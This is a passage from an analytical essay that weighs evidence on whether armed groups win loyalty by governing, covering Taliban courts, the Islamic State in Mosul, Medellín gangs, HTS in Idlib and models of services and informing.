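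The state's courts had more problems than weak enforcement. Villagers had to travel a long way, pay fees and often bribes, and wait behind a backlog that included disputes from the 1980s. Western countries had spent a billion dollars on the system. In Spin Boldak, a largely Pashto-speaking district on the border, a judge who didn't speak Pashto sat in a newly built courthouse and heard two or three cases a month. In a Gallup poll released in October 2014, 25 per cent of Afghans said they had confidence in the national judiciary. John Sopko, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, told Congress in 2020 that three Afghans he worked with had each advised their families to use the Taliban's courts. Because the state's courts were slower, more expensive, more corrupt and less familiar than the Taliban's, their failure doesn't show which of these problems Afghans minded most.

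The Taliban's verdicts were not always final. In 1999, the first Taliban government divided disputed land in Jaghori, a district of Ghazni province, into three parts, but nobody enforced the decision, according to the Afghan news outlet Rukhshana Media. Jackson found that when control of an area changed, people often brought the same case again before the new authority. The government and the Taliban both knew this, and the Taliban stole land deeds and court files from government offices so they would have the records.

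Losers were also less content than Aywaz appeared to be. In Helmand, a teenager named Abdul accidentally broke another boy's arm while they were playing. The injured boy's parents went to the Taliban to get the medical bills paid, and panicked when the judge sent Abdul to jail. Airstrikes often targeted Taliban jails, and Abdul's death in one might have started a feud between the two families. The parents begged the judge to release him and ended up paying his fine, which in effect meant paying themselves.

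### Measuring the effect of a court

Stories like these can't show how many people changed their minds. Grasse and colleagues tried to find out by combining data on courts, opinions and violence. Field researchers had asked Taliban officials, and separately elders and tribal leaders, where the Taliban had courts in 2011, 2012 and 2013. The data on opinions came from ANQAR, a quarterly household survey that NATO commissioned between late 2008 and May 2014. The data on violence came from incident logs from the military and a safety office for aid agencies.

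A simple comparison of districts with and without courts would mislead, because the Taliban chose where to send judges and may have chosen places where opinion was already moving their way. Grasse and colleagues therefore used trajectory balancing. Suppose that in the three years before a judge arrived in one district, the share of people willing to use a state court was 50, 48 and then 46 per cent. No single district without a Taliban court followed that path, but one went from 60 to 56 to 52 and another stayed at 40, so the average of the two did. If those two are at 50 and 40 the next year, their average of 45 is the best guess at what the first district's figure would have been without the judge. If the actual figure is 38, the estimated effect of the court is a fall of 7 points.

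These numbers are invented, and the actual method weights all the districts that never had courts so that together they match the average path of those that did. Its main results were:

| Outcome | Average level | Estimated effect of courts |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a dispute to a state court | 46% of respondents | −7.2 points |
| Say a Taliban return would be good for the country | 21% of respondents | +5.1 points |
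| Say the government has more local influence than its opponents | 71% of respondents | −7.4 points |
| At least one violent dispute between civilians in the year | 47% of districts | −9 points |
| At least one such dispute over property | 15% of districts | −6 points |
| At least one recorded crime | 38% of districts | −1 point (no clear change) |
| At least one case of insurgents intimidating civilians | 25% of districts | +15 points |

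The averages in the first three rows cover the whole sample, and the others cover districts without courts. People also rated the government's performance lower after courts arrived. Grasse and colleagues found little difference between Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban draw most of their members, and other Afghans.

Attacks rose too. The aid agencies' log recorded about 11 more incidents a year involving armed opposition groups in districts with courts than in districts without them, which averaged 16. It also recorded about 8 more incidents a year involving roadside bombs, against an average of 12. The estimate from the military's log is 34 more close-range attacks a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 64.

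The most relevant result is the change in the share of people who said a Taliban return would be good for the country, because it comes closest to measuring support rather than compliance. That share rose by about a quarter, from a low base. Across the whole sample, about four in five people did not say a return would be good. A district that started at that average and gained five points would still have had nearly three-quarters of its people unpersuaded, though some of them may have been indifferent rather than hostile.

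The fall in willingness to use state courts doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred the Taliban's courts. Interviewers asked where people would take a dispute if they had one, and those who gave up on state courts might have planned to go to the elders instead. None of the main questions was about whether the Taliban had a right to rule, so the results provide almost no direct evidence of whether people saw the Taliban as legitimate.

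### What else could explain the change

Trajectory balancing accounts for trends that began before the courts did. As a check, Grasse and colleagues tested for effects as if the courts had arrived in 2010 or 2011, before they really had. Two of the thirty tests found an effect, about as many as chance would produce. The main results also held when they accounted for the Taliban's existing influence in each district.

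They could not account for the Taliban's expectations. If the leadership sent judges to districts where it thought the government was about to weaken, opinion would have shifted and attacks would have risen there even without the judges. I suspect this explains part of the rise in attacks, since American troops were leaving during the period and the Taliban had good reason to plan around their departure.

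The population may have changed as well. Jackson found that many people who disliked Taliban rule and could afford to leave had moved to the cities, and that the Taliban forced out some families with sons in the police or army. If critics leave, average opinion becomes more favourable even if nobody changes their mind. But departures alone would have raised support from 21 to 26 per cent only if about a quarter of those who did not favour the Taliban had left and every supporter had stayed. So departures could explain some of the rise but probably not all of it.

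Fear is harder to rule out, because the Taliban were intimidating more civilians just as more civilians said they would welcome a Taliban government. Grasse and colleagues found that refusals to answer did not increase, though they presumably would have if people had become afraid to answer honestly. The results were also the same among respondents who said they felt very comfortable during the interview. These checks help, but someone frightened enough to praise the Taliban may also claim to be comfortable. In *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan*, a 2024 article in The Diplomat about their study, Grasse and colleagues suggest that respondents may instead have understated their approval of the Taliban because the American government was collecting the survey.

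Even if the courts caused the whole change, it isn't clear how. The fall in land disputes would fit people gaining a vested interest in the Taliban's survival, and the rise in intimidation would fit courts making coercion easier. Both could have happened at once, as argued in the study. But the data describe whole districts, so they can't be used to compare families that won their cases with those that lost, or people who came to admire the judges with those who came to fear them.

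The evidence is weakest on whether people's opinions of the courts affected the fighting. Among 62,199 people in later rounds of the survey, those who would use a government court were about 14 points more likely to say they would report a roadside bomb. Nobody had asked that question before the Taliban's courts arrived, so we can't know whether those courts changed the answers. The Diplomat article goes further than the study, saying that people were less willing to report bombs after seeing Taliban justice in their district. The study found no consistent change in whether people joined the insurgents.

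### A service that also watched people

Baczko and Antonio Giustozzi, a historian of the Taliban who supplied the field reports on court locations, emphasized coercion more than the phrase "rebel service" suggests. Their 2014 article described judges who came to a village uninvited to ask about a particular dispute, presumably because the Taliban's intelligence network had reported it. They concluded that the Taliban saw its judiciary partly as a way to get inside rural communities. Informants who reported disputes could also report who was helping the government.

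The Taliban's military and intelligence officials, rather than the ordinary civil courts, dealt with accused spies, and the penalty could be death. In Kunduz, mosques broadcast the confessions of condemned men after Friday prayers. Even so, people told Jackson that the procedure had become more careful, and that an execution often required several witnesses and the governor's approval. Some expected the Taliban to punish a commander who killed without permission. This is close to the selective punishment that makes obedience the safer choice. The Taliban also ran the land courts, so a villager could reasonably have approved of those courts while dreading the way the Taliban dealt with accused spies.

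The Taliban also enforced rules that many people disliked, and the content of those rules mattered. In many of the places that Jackson studied, they banned television and smartphones, limited men's hair to an inch, and required everyone to pray at the mosque. A man in Kunduz said that people who missed prayers had to stand in a cold river, and that the purpose was to humiliate them. Teenage boys in Helmand grew their hair anyway and hid it under their caps. They complied when a patrol was near, which suggests that they didn't feel obliged to follow the rule. A former teacher from Kunduz knew the rules were coming and had time to prepare, but he left because he would not live under them. Kilcullen's theory has difficulty explaining his decision, because he could have had predictable order and rejected it.

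The lack of open protest also doesn't mean that people were satisfied. In 2017 government soldiers set up posts in a bazaar in Andar, and local businessmen marched to Ghazni city to demand that they leave. The Taliban then banned people from trading at a bazaar where soldiers had taken up positions, and blocked the paved part of a main road. Nobody marched in response, though a few businessmen asked the Taliban to reopen the bazaar, without success. One resident told Sahil Afghan that the Taliban would find the organiser of any protest and label him a government agent. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Living with the Taleban (3)* reports that residents of Dasht-e Archi, a district of Kunduz, also found protest impossible, though the Taliban sometimes responded to local concerns.

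The evidence on how much the Taliban cared about public opinion is mixed. They took petitions from elders, and by 2020 their officials in Andar had stopped bothering men with trimmed beards. When Taliban fighters there confiscated villagers' televisions, Taliban officials stopped them within days. But Alikhel, in *Living with the Taleban (2)*, found that people in Nad Ali, a district of Helmand, had extremely limited ways to influence Taliban decisions. He also found signs of corruption among the Taliban there, though less than in the government.

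### Which came first, governing or control?

Kalyvas argues that people collaborate with whoever controls their area, which would make the courts a result of military success. Jackson argues the reverse: "Governance does not come after the capture of territory, but precedes it."

A good deal of evidence supports her view. The Taliban had hundreds of judges by 2010, when the number of American troops was still growing, and two years later most of their provincial governors could not stay in their provinces for fear of being killed. The judge in the vineyard case ruled in 2008, before the Taliban fully controlled Andar. Khan and Aywaz lived in a city held by the government and travelled to Pakistan for a verdict. Taliban officials also collected tax inside Kunduz in 2015–16, while the government held the city (Mehran, Habib and Riedel 2023, in *Rebel Governance*). By the time of Jackson's research,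 the movement was collecting the state electricity company's bills in at least eight of the country's 34 provinces, though it had not built the power lines or captured most of the towns they supplied. It also controlled around a quarter of the country's mobile phone coverage.

But the courts still relied on force. A judge who threatens to burn down a house needs men nearby who will do it. The Taliban set up courts before they had exclusive control of an area, but after they were able to hurt people there. That timing is a problem for the view that an armed group must drive out its rivals before it can offer predictable rules. It isn't much of a problem for Kalyvas, who recognises several degrees of control between none and total.

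Jackson mostly chose districts where the Taliban's influence had long been well established, which are the places where the courts had succeeded. To test whether governing leads to control, a researcher would also need districts where the Taliban sent judges but failed to take over. Military events could also explain the Taliban's gains. The number of foreign troops in Afghanistan fell from about 150,000 in 2012 to roughly 13,500 in 2017. NATO's estimate of the share of districts under government control or influence fell from 72 per cent in November 2015 to 56 per cent in October 2017. The Taliban might have gained much of that territory without judges, though they might have found it harder to govern.

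I think *Rebel rule of law*, a 2020 paper by Jackson and the political scientist Florian Weigand, gets the relationship about right. They found that the courts helped the Taliban consolidate control and make civilians follow their rules, and that the Taliban used the courts to displace village elders as well as the state. So Afghans turned to the Taliban partly because the Taliban had been weakening the alternatives.

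### Only better than the government

*Why Did the Taliban Win (Again) in Afghanistan?* (Weigand, 2022) portrays the Taliban as mediocre rulers with an exceptionally weak competitor. Weigand argues that they could win support without governing well, as long as they seemed less bad than the state. Afghans had little say over the conduct of the war and widely believed that elections were rigged, so they judged the authorities mainly by their everyday dealings with them. The state officials they met often wanted money.

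This helps to explain why the government got so little credit for schools and clinics. It and foreign donors paid for nearly all of them, even in Taliban areas, while residents of Andar said that the Taliban spent none of their tax revenue on services. But the Taliban did supervise services. They checked whether teachers and doctors had come to work and docked the pay of those who hadn't, and in 2017 they pressed aid agencies in at least 14 provinces to improve rural health care. Sahil Afghan thinks that they turned this monitoring into goodwill. How officials behaved seems to have counted for more than who provided the most services, since otherwise Afghans would have favoured the government, but none of these studies compared the two.

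The Taliban also made the state worse. After each big attack, officials retreated further behind blast walls and into armoured cars. Ordinary people had no such protection, and being near a government compound or convoy put them at greater risk from the next bomb. Weigand cites research from 2014 and 2015 in which rural Afghans commonly described the state as distant and as a project for corrupt elites and foreigners. According to UN figures he gives, the Taliban killed or injured 4,904 civilians in 2019, about twice as many as the international and Afghan government forces combined. This is a problem for a theory that says people mainly want safety. The most likely explanation is that the danger was unevenly spread. Someone in a village with a Taliban judge may have felt safer than a shopkeeper in Kabul, where the Taliban set off bombs.

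Weigand attributes the Taliban's victory in 2021 to an intervention with contradictory aims, a president who trusted few people outside his palace, and an American withdrawal agreement that left the Taliban with little reason to bargain with Kabul. He does not attribute it to the courts. The provincial capitals fell in under two weeks, and land verdicts did not change that quickly. The courts help more to explain why so few people resisted. Indifference helps an advancing army, and in survey experiments in late 2020, according to the Diplomat article, more than 60 per cent of Afghans supported peace and were indifferent to the Taliban being in control.

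### After the rival disappeared

Since August 2021, litigants have had no state court as an alternative, so the number of people who use Taliban judges is no longer evidence that anyone prefers them. Grasse and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Taliban's courts had won some praise for clearing a huge backlog of cases and for being less corrupt than the old courts, though they were harsh and offered little due process. They also described a stagnant economy, a growing threat from the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and a steep decline in girls' education.

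It also tries to explain why the Taliban have not faced a serious rebellion, as they did in the 1990s, when regional and ethnic armies refused to submit to them. It suggests that Afghans gambled on peace, partly because the courts had shown them that some government would continue. That is possible, but people would also stay quiet if they were exhausted, or had no foreign backer and no organisation left to join. The lack of rebellion alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

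Two studies give some reason to think that the Taliban's appeal would weaken after victory. In *Rebel governance, rebel legitimacy, and external intervention*, Terpstra (2020) compared three phases of the movement's history and found that its moral claims resonated most when foreigners were intervening. Mehran and colleagues studied Taliban videos, magazines and codes of conduct up to 2021 and found a shift over time from moral claims towards practical ones. Once foreign forces had left, the moral claims would probably resonate less, and the Taliban's support would depend more on delivering the practical results it had promised.

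Land is a hard test for the Taliban's courts because, once the war ended, judges had to take up the large old disputes they had put off until then. In several districts the new authorities took land that they said earlier governments had distributed unfairly and gave it to other people. A former member of parliament quoted in *In Afghanistan, who has the guns gets the land*, a news report carried by bdnews24, said people in Takhar province had begun to doubt that the Taliban could run the country any better than their predecessors, since they were following the same practices. By contrast, Samim's *Finding Business Opportunity after Conflict* describes a flourishing economy in Andar and links it to the return of security and the community's past loyalty to the Taliban. If loyalty helps decide who prospers, the Taliban's favour depends on more than whether people follow public rules.

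Violent disputes over land have not ended either. In August 2026, the operator of a loading machine was killed in one in Ghazni city, the capital of the province that includes Andar (Jumazada, 2026, *Afghanistan*, Pajhwok Afghan News). A single killing can't show whether such disputes have become more or less common since the Taliban's judges lost their competitors.

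## Does the claim hold for other armed groups that governed?

The Taliban eventually beat an unusually weak state, so it is easy to give their courts too much credit for the victory. Armed groups in other positions are a harder test of the claim. The Islamic State governed the Iraqi city of Mosul in great detail and still lost it. The gangs of Medellín, in Colombia, govern alongside a rich and capable city government that they do not want to overthrow. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which ran the Syrian province of Idlib, took over Syria, but only after Turkish troops had shielded it for years.

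### Why most people stayed in Mosul

The Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014 and held it for about three years. *Perspectives on the rebel social contract* (Revkin and Ahram, 2020) describes charters, published in Mosul, Raqqa and other cities, in which the group promised residents Islamic courts, security for themselves and their property, and public services. In return, residents had to obey, pay taxes and follow the group's version of Sunni Islam. The group also had offices that took complaints against its own members. After several people in the Syrian city of al-Bab complained that a traffic policeman was extorting money, officials investigated him, found him guilty and executed him.

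Few armed groups have come closer than the Islamic State to the wide-ranging system of rules that Kilcullen describes. If he is right, most people under its rule should have submitted to it, and most did at least stay. *Competitive Governance and Displacement Decisions Under Rebel Rule* (2021), by the legal scholar and political scientist Mara Revkin, compares people who stayed in Mosul with people who left. Revkin surveyed about 1,400 residents door to door after Iraqi forces had retaken the city, and interviewed some of them at length. According to Ratner's *Civilian Decisions in Conflict*, an account of her results, three-quarters of the population was still there after eight months of the group's rule, although it had let people come and go at first.

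People who thought government had improved under the Islamic State were more likely to have stayed than people who saw no change or a decline. Stayers were also more likely than leavers to call the group's taxes and services fairer than the Iraqi state's. A school administrator who had stayed told Revkin that in the first six months the city was the cleanest they had ever seen it.

Revkin claims only "some" support for the idea that civilians choose between competing governments. Money, family, information, ideology and fear also influenced who left. Almost everyone who left said fear of the Islamic State was a large part of why, and many who stayed thought leaving would be more dangerous than staying. Someone who stayed for that reason may have had no opinion of the group's government.

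The survey also relies on memory, and people who stayed may recall the early months kindly because that justifies their choice. But they were answering under an Iraqi government that punished suspected collaborators, so they also had reason to hide any approval.

More seriously, Revkin could interview only leavers who had come back. Most in her sample had left after the start of 2015, which suggests that they waited to see how the new rulers behaved. But McCants and Revkin, in *Experts weigh in*, cite an estimate that as many as 500,000 of the city's 1.7 million people fled when the group arrived. Many were Shia, Christian or tied to the government, and they were probably less likely to return and answer a survey. Her sample therefore probably overstates how many people waited and judged the group by its performance.

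The Islamic State claimed the right to kill or enslave Yezidis, a religious minority it considered unbelievers, so Yezidis could not make themselves safe by obeying. By contrast, a Syrian from Aleppo told Revkin that he disliked the bans on music and smoking but felt sure that anyone who followed the rules would be completely safe. A ruler can be predictable towards one part of a population and murderous towards another, so Kilcullen's theory, which he frames as dominating "a population", can explain obedience only among people who get safety in return.

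### Cleaner streets and hidden cigarettes

People can stay in a city without obeying its rulers. In 2018, Isak Svensson and three colleagues at Uppsala University surveyed 1,022 people who were living in Mosul when the Islamic State arrived, and reported the results in *How ordinary Iraqis resisted the Islamic State*, an article reposted by Almendron. Respondents answered privately on a digital device.

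| Kind of resistance | Examples | Share who reported at least one act |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Skipping prayers, smoking, drinking, playing music, shaving, working slowly on purpose | 83% |
| Non-cooperation | Not paying taxes, refusing to deal with the courts, withdrawing from schools and universities | 62% |
| Open | Demonstrating, displaying hostile slogans, confronting members of the group | 22% |

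Only 6 per cent said they had joined a public demonstration. *Confronting the Caliphate* (Svensson and Finnbogason, 2019) argues that open resistance is more likely where jihadists impose their rule by force and existing organisations can mobilise people. It compares three jihadist-run territories and finds civil resistance only in northern Mali.

The totals in the table make disobedience look more widespread than it was. No more than 37 per cent of respondents reported any single act, so most people complied with any given rule. Someone who smoked one cigarette indoors counts as a resister, even if he only wanted to smoke. People also had good reason to exaggerate their defiance once the Islamic State had lost. Svensson and colleagues think that respondents mostly told the truth, partly because the vast majority also said that the group had improved the way the city was run, which someone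 trying to look like an opponent is unlikely to have said.

Most of these people said that government had improved, and most also broke its rules. Someone could do both. Imagine a shopkeeper who is glad that the rubbish collectors come every day and that he no longer has to bribe anyone. He stays because his mother is too ill to travel and he might lose the shop. He shuts the shop at prayer time, when patrols are about, but he under-reports his stock to the tax collector and smokes at home. He would be delighted to see the Islamic State go.

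The shopkeeper's dislike is consistent with Kilcullen's theory, but his disobedience is hard to explain if safety outweighs everything else. The Islamic State publicly whipped people for alleged tax evasion and for teaching private classes. Many residents apparently risked such punishment for money, schooling or ordinary pleasures. Residents obeyed the group most where somebody was watching, as people did with the Taliban's rules on hair.

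Outward support could be misleading too. ScienceNordic reports that Aarseth, who interviewed teachers, professors and parents, believes some residents called themselves "brothers" of the group to get health care for their children. Revkin and Ahram put more weight on praise from people who had fled, since those people had no reason to flatter the group. One man from Aleppo recalled paying five bribes a day to different armed factions before the Islamic State came and stopped this.

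Some of the evidence does favour Kilcullen. In *Does the Islamic State Have a "Social Contract"?*, Revkin used interviews with 88 Syrians and Iraqis to argue that people were more likely to resist taxes and conscription where Islamic State demanded them before it had set up courts and services. One interviewee's cousin joined the group because its court had quickly settled a decades-old land dispute, even though it ruled against his own family. A vested interest can't explain his decision, and he seems to have admired the procedure, much as one losing litigant accepted a Taliban verdict because the judges had followed the Sharia.

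### How opinion changed

When the Islamic State took a new area, it first restored water and electricity and went after thieves and murderers. It sometimes gave out free or cheap bread. Preachers politely asked people to stop smoking. Beatings, fines and heavy taxes came later.

By late 2015, residents were calling Mosul a nightmare and a big prison, but Revkin noted that many of them still thought the city was better run than before. One said there was water almost all the time and electricity round the clock. She suggested that people had at first compared life under the Islamic State with the bombings, assassinations and failing services that came before it. Once they got used to the improvement, she suggested, they noticed that the group was charging more for water and power, punishing more offences and drawing more airstrikes. Many people had also stayed because they expected its rule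 to collapse within months, and it had not.

Her evidence was anecdotal, and polls taken in the city suggest the opposite. In the Washington Institute's *Islamic State new inside views*, the pollster Munqith Dagher said that the share of respondents in Mosul who thought their lives had improved rose from 21 per cent in June 2015 to 55 per cent in a later survey. The share who felt that the group represented their views and interests rose from 10 per cent in June 2014 to 39 per cent in the later survey. Fear and the departure of the group's critics may each have produced some of that rise. The two later figures also imply that at least 16 per cent of respondents thought life had improved but did not feel that the group represented them.

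If opinion of the group did decline, there are at least two explanations, with different implications for Kilcullen's theory. Revkin and Ahram write that support seems to have eroded as repression grew, services broke down and leaders failed to discipline junior members who broke the group's own rules. Kilcullen's theory predicts that a group will lose the population if its enforcement is erratic and its services fail. But if residents turned against the group while services still worked, because it taxed them too much and flogged them for smoking, then they cared about what the rules required. Both probably happened at different times.

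Popular discontent did not end Islamic State rule in Mosul in any case. Iraqi forces did, with the help of foreign airstrikes.

### Two governments on the same street

Medellín has 2.6 million people, high tax revenues and a professional civil service. It also has about 350 small gangs called combos, with at least one in almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. Many of them break up fights, collect debts, punish thieves and settle quarrels between neighbours. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of them in prison, and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019.

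Survey respondents reported how often the state and the combo stepped in when any of 17 common problems arose. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the state scored 0.41 and the combos 0.34. In 31 per cent of neighbourhoods, residents said that the combo responded more often than the state did. Residents also found combos quicker and easier to reach. The combo is always there, whereas city offices close on Colombia's many public holidays and a large share of their staff are off work between December and January because of how their contracts run.

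Combos sell protection for a weekly fee that people call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median payment is about $1 for a household and $2 for a business. About half of respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay, and the rest expected only to lose the combo's protection. Eighty-nine per cent of businesses disapproved of the fee, but only 27 per cent said it was too high. By comparison, 54 per cent said their city taxes were too high.

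Residents seem to put up with the combos for reasons other than consistency. People expect the state and community leaders to be impartial, whereas some combos openly favour whoever hires them or has the closest connections. One community leader said that anyone who gets into a fight must pay a fine set by the combo, whoever started it. A theory built on predictable rules implies that people will prefer the more rule-bound provider, but many residents take certain disputes to the combos, which are faster.

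Residents are also ambivalent about the combos. They rated the combos 0.43 and the state 0.58 on another scale from 0 to 1, which combined trust, fairness and satisfaction. In all, 46 per cent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. Some of the others were content with the combo's work, and some feared what would replace it.

### More police, more gang rule

If rule-makers compete for the same people, as Kilcullen believes, strengthening the state should weaken gangs. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a change in the city's internal boundaries.

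In 1987 the city council divided Medellín's 6 districts into 16. Police and dispute-resolution offices served only their own district, so some blocks near a new border were no longer covered by their nearest station, while blocks just across the border still were. Over the following decades the city nearly tripled its police per head and raised security spending about twentyfold. As the state grew, blocks that had been almost identical in 1987 were therefore at different distances from the police and offices that served them.

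By 2019, residents on blocks 400 metres closer to the state's offices found the state about 12 per cent more accessible. They also reported 23 per cent more governing by the combo (the local gang), and found the combo 17 per cent more accessible. The combos had responded to the state by governing more. Some evidence suggests that they did so mainly near profitable drug markets, and that distance from the state's offices made no difference elsewhere.

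Combo leaders had already given the researchers a reason. Their main income comes from selling drugs, and street fights and robberies bring police, who scare off customers and seize the drugs. One member, whose headquarters was across the road from a police station, said the police let the combo work as long as nothing bad happened. A combo near a station has more to gain from keeping the street quiet than a combo the police seldom visit.

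The researchers put this argument into a model. When state presence rises a little, the gang governs more if

λπ − γ > 0.

*π* is what the gang could earn from drugs and its other business on the block. *γ* is larger when residents can more easily use the state's services instead of the gang's. *λ* measures how much more the gang's own governing protects its profits when the state comes closer. The condition assumes that each extra bit of governing protects the profits less than the one before. With invented values of 0.5 for *γ* and 0.01 for *λ*, the left side is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on a block where the profits are worth 20, so the gang loses customers to the state and governs less. On a block where the profits are worth 100, the left side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the gang governs more. In rich districts the state is so dominant that extra effort by a gang would achieve little, which may be why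 gangs seldom govern there despite the demand for drugs.

Nobody measured gang rule block by block before 2019, so the result depends on the assumption that the council did not draw the borders around gang territory. The researchers compared the paired blocks on 17 characteristics, such as education, altitude and distance to a health centre, and found significant differences on only two.

Combo leaders also said that governing well makes residents loyal, so they warn the gang about police and refuse to inform on it. Across the city, residents rated combos as more legitimate in neighbourhoods where combos governed more, but the border comparison showed no sign that governing caused this. In areas with large drug markets, being closer to the state led to more combo rule but lower legitimacy for both the combo and the state, apparently because residents disliked the drug trade and the disorder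 it brought. The leaders may have overestimated residents' gratitude, or residents may have disliked the combos even more if they hadn't governed.

### An experiment with city services

More police might provoke gangs in a way that more civil servants would not. From April 2018 to December 2019, the city gave 40 small areas, picked at random from 80, far more attention from its civilian staff. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues helped design the programme and reported its results in *State-Building in the City* (2026). Each of the 40 areas got a full-time liaison officer, who organised meetings, trained community leaders and referred people's problems to the right office. This meant one officer for every nine blocks, instead of the usual one for about 540. A task force dealt with complaints about problems such as missed rubbish collections and broken playgrounds.

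On average, residents barely noticed, and neither their opinion of the state nor their sense of security improved. An abstract for an earlier version of *Gang rule* also reported no decrease in gang rule. Combos mostly regarded the liaison officers as harmless, since they worried about the police instead.

The programme's effects varied with how strong the state already was, which the researchers had not expected. Where the state had been relatively strong, its legitimacy rose by roughly 10 per cent, and reported crimes and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 40 per cent. Where gangs had been stronger, residents reported seeing less of the city's staff than people in similar areas without the programme did, and their opinion of the state may have worsened slightly. The most likely reason is that officials there promised help and then failed to deliver it. That fits Kilcullen's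 theory well, since an unreliable provider gained nothing from being more visible. But the finding comes from splitting a sample of 80 areas in two, and the researchers urge caution.

The researchers first asked community leaders whether the combo or the state mostly dealt with each kind of problem, as though one could gain only if the other lost. They later asked about each separately and found that both were active in many areas. On average, neither came close to meeting the demand for order, so both could grow at the same time.

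This may not apply to wars. A Medellín resident can call both the police and the combo, whereas an Afghan villager who dealt with both sides risked his life. *Gang rule* cites research suggesting that military action and state services did push out rural insurgents, perhaps because those insurgents relied less on local profits. Still, Tivoli Gardens, Kilcullen's favourite urban example, was much more like Medellín than a war.

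The study also draws a contrast with El Salvador, where gangs extorted residents, provided little or no order and did not try to win residents' loyalty. The country has almost no retail drug trade, so the gangs had less need to keep the streets quiet. Their control counts against the claim that a group must provide a wide range of services to hold a neighbourhood, although they may have faced no rival that offered more.

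### From Idlib to Damascus

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, or HTS, grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. In November 2017 it backed a new civilian administration in Idlib, the Salvation Government, which ran courts, ministries and local councils. A company linked to HTS dominated fuel imports from Turkey, and from 2021 another company brought in Turkish electricity. In December 2024, HTS led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and within days the head of the Salvation Government became Syria's caretaker prime minister.

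HTS mostly gained military control before it administered territory, as Kalyvas would expect, so its case supports the theory less than it first appears to. HTS defeated its strongest rival in Idlib in July 2017, before the Salvation Government existed, and that government took over most of the rebel-held area only after HTS had beaten other groups in January 2019. HTS also could not defend the province alone. In early 2020 a Syrian and Russian offensive was overrunning it, until Turkey sent thousands of troops and agreed a ceasefire with Russia.

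The final offensive took less than two weeks. Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Assad's ally Hezbollah, and many Syrian soldiers left their posts. Most people in Aleppo, Hama and Damascus had never used an HTS court, so they can't have accepted the group because of how its courts had treated them. Governing probably helped HTS less directly. Taxes and the fuel trade paid for an army, and the province was a fairly secure place to train it. When HTS took over the ministries in Damascus, it had officials who could run them.

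Some people in Idlib had also been discontented. From February 2024, protesters in several towns demanded that the leader of HTS, Abu Mohammed al-Jolani, step down. Reports that detainees had been tortured, and that one had died, set off the protests, but people also complained about taxes and monopolies. HTS released some prisoners and promised reforms, and later arrested protesters and broke up demonstrations. DIIS's *Confronting the caliphate* reports more than 600 earlier village-level protests, between 2014 and 2018, in areas of Syria under jihadist groups. The protesters of 2024 lived under one of the more orderly governments in wartime Syria and still wanted its leader gone, though they presumably went on buying its fuel.

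Jolani, who now uses his original name, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president in January 2025. His government has not offered everyone the same safety. In March 2025, violence on the coast killed some 1,400 people, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority. Fighters on the government's side killed many of them. In January 2026, government troops took Raqqa and other mainly Arab areas from a Kurdish-led administration within days. The administration had run its own courts and services there for years, but these did not give people enough reason to fight for it once the military balance had changed.

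### Do rebels with courts win more often?

Individual cases can mislead, because researchers tend to study groups that governed extensively or won. A comparison across many wars would be better, but it requires a definition of a court. *Rebel Justice during Armed Conflict* uses data on rebel judicial processes from 1946 to 2011 and includes ad hoc trials, truth commissions, amnesties and reparations. Counting all of these will give a much higher number than counting only groups with permanent judges who hear land disputes. A 2022 essay on the blog Armed Groups and International Law argues that courts are central to rebel rule in many places because people everywhere need someone to settle disputes.

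In *Rebel Use of Law and Courts* (2019), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg reviewed the evidence and found that rebel groups with courts were not more likely to win. This counts against the view that insurgents defeat a government by out-administering it. It matters less for Kilcullen's main claim, which is about who dominates a district. The Islamic State, for example, dominated Mosul for three years before losing it to a stronger coalition.

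The finding also doesn't prove that courts are useless for winning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that courts raise a group's chance of victory from 10 to 15 per cent against a strong state and from 30 to 35 per cent against a weak one. Suppose also that groups fighting strong states build courts more often, because their wars last longer. If 80 of 100 groups with courts face strong states and the rest face weak ones, 19 will win on average. If 100 groups without courts are split evenly between strong and weak states, 20 will win on average. The groups without courts win slightly more often, even though courts raised the chance of victory for every group that had them. The comparison could equally overstate the benefit of courts, since a group that is already winning has more territory in which to set them up. *New Directions in Rebel Governance Research*, by Loyle, Cunningham and colleagues,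 lists the role of territorial control among the field's open questions.

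## Do electricity, water and aid buy loyalty?

The Taliban's judges and Medellín's combos mostly provided rules, courts and safety. Rulers can also provide electricity, water, food and money. Kilcullen groups courts with basic services, but they may affect people differently. Someone who wins a land case needs the court to survive, while villagers can keep drawing water from a well whoever governs them. An AI system that ran the utilities would mainly provide services like water and electricity, and the evidence that such services win people over is more mixed than the evidence on courts.

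American commanders in Iraq believed that providing services won loyalty. General Chiarelli took over the army's day-to-day operations there in early 2006. His men compared maps of insurgent activity with maps of access to electricity and drinkable water, and found that attacks were more common where those services were lacking, according to a New Yorker article quoted in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011). But the maps can't show whether people helped the insurgents because the power was off, or the power was off because insurgents had kept the engineers away.

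### Why a village would inform

Berman and colleagues' model of how services might reduce violence treats an insurgency as a contest over information. American and Iraqi forces could usually win a fight once they knew where fighters were or where a bomb was buried, but they often lacked this information, which some residents had.

The model has three players (a government, a rebel group and a community), and events happen in this order:

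1. Chance determines how strongly the community leans towards the rebels. Only the community knows the answer.
2. The government chooses how much to spend on services and how hard to pursue the rebels. At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt against the government.
3. The community sees what both sides have done, and decides how much to tell the government. It can do so anonymously.
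4. Either the government or the rebels end up in control of the area.

The community informs if

n < g + v.

Here *n* is how much it would dislike living under the government rather than the rebels, *g* is how much it values the government's services, and *v* is the harm it suffers from the rebels' attacks on the government, for example by being caught in crossfire. The services are a reason to inform because in the model they stop if the rebels take over. The attacks are also a reason to inform, because they do damage only where the rebels are in control.

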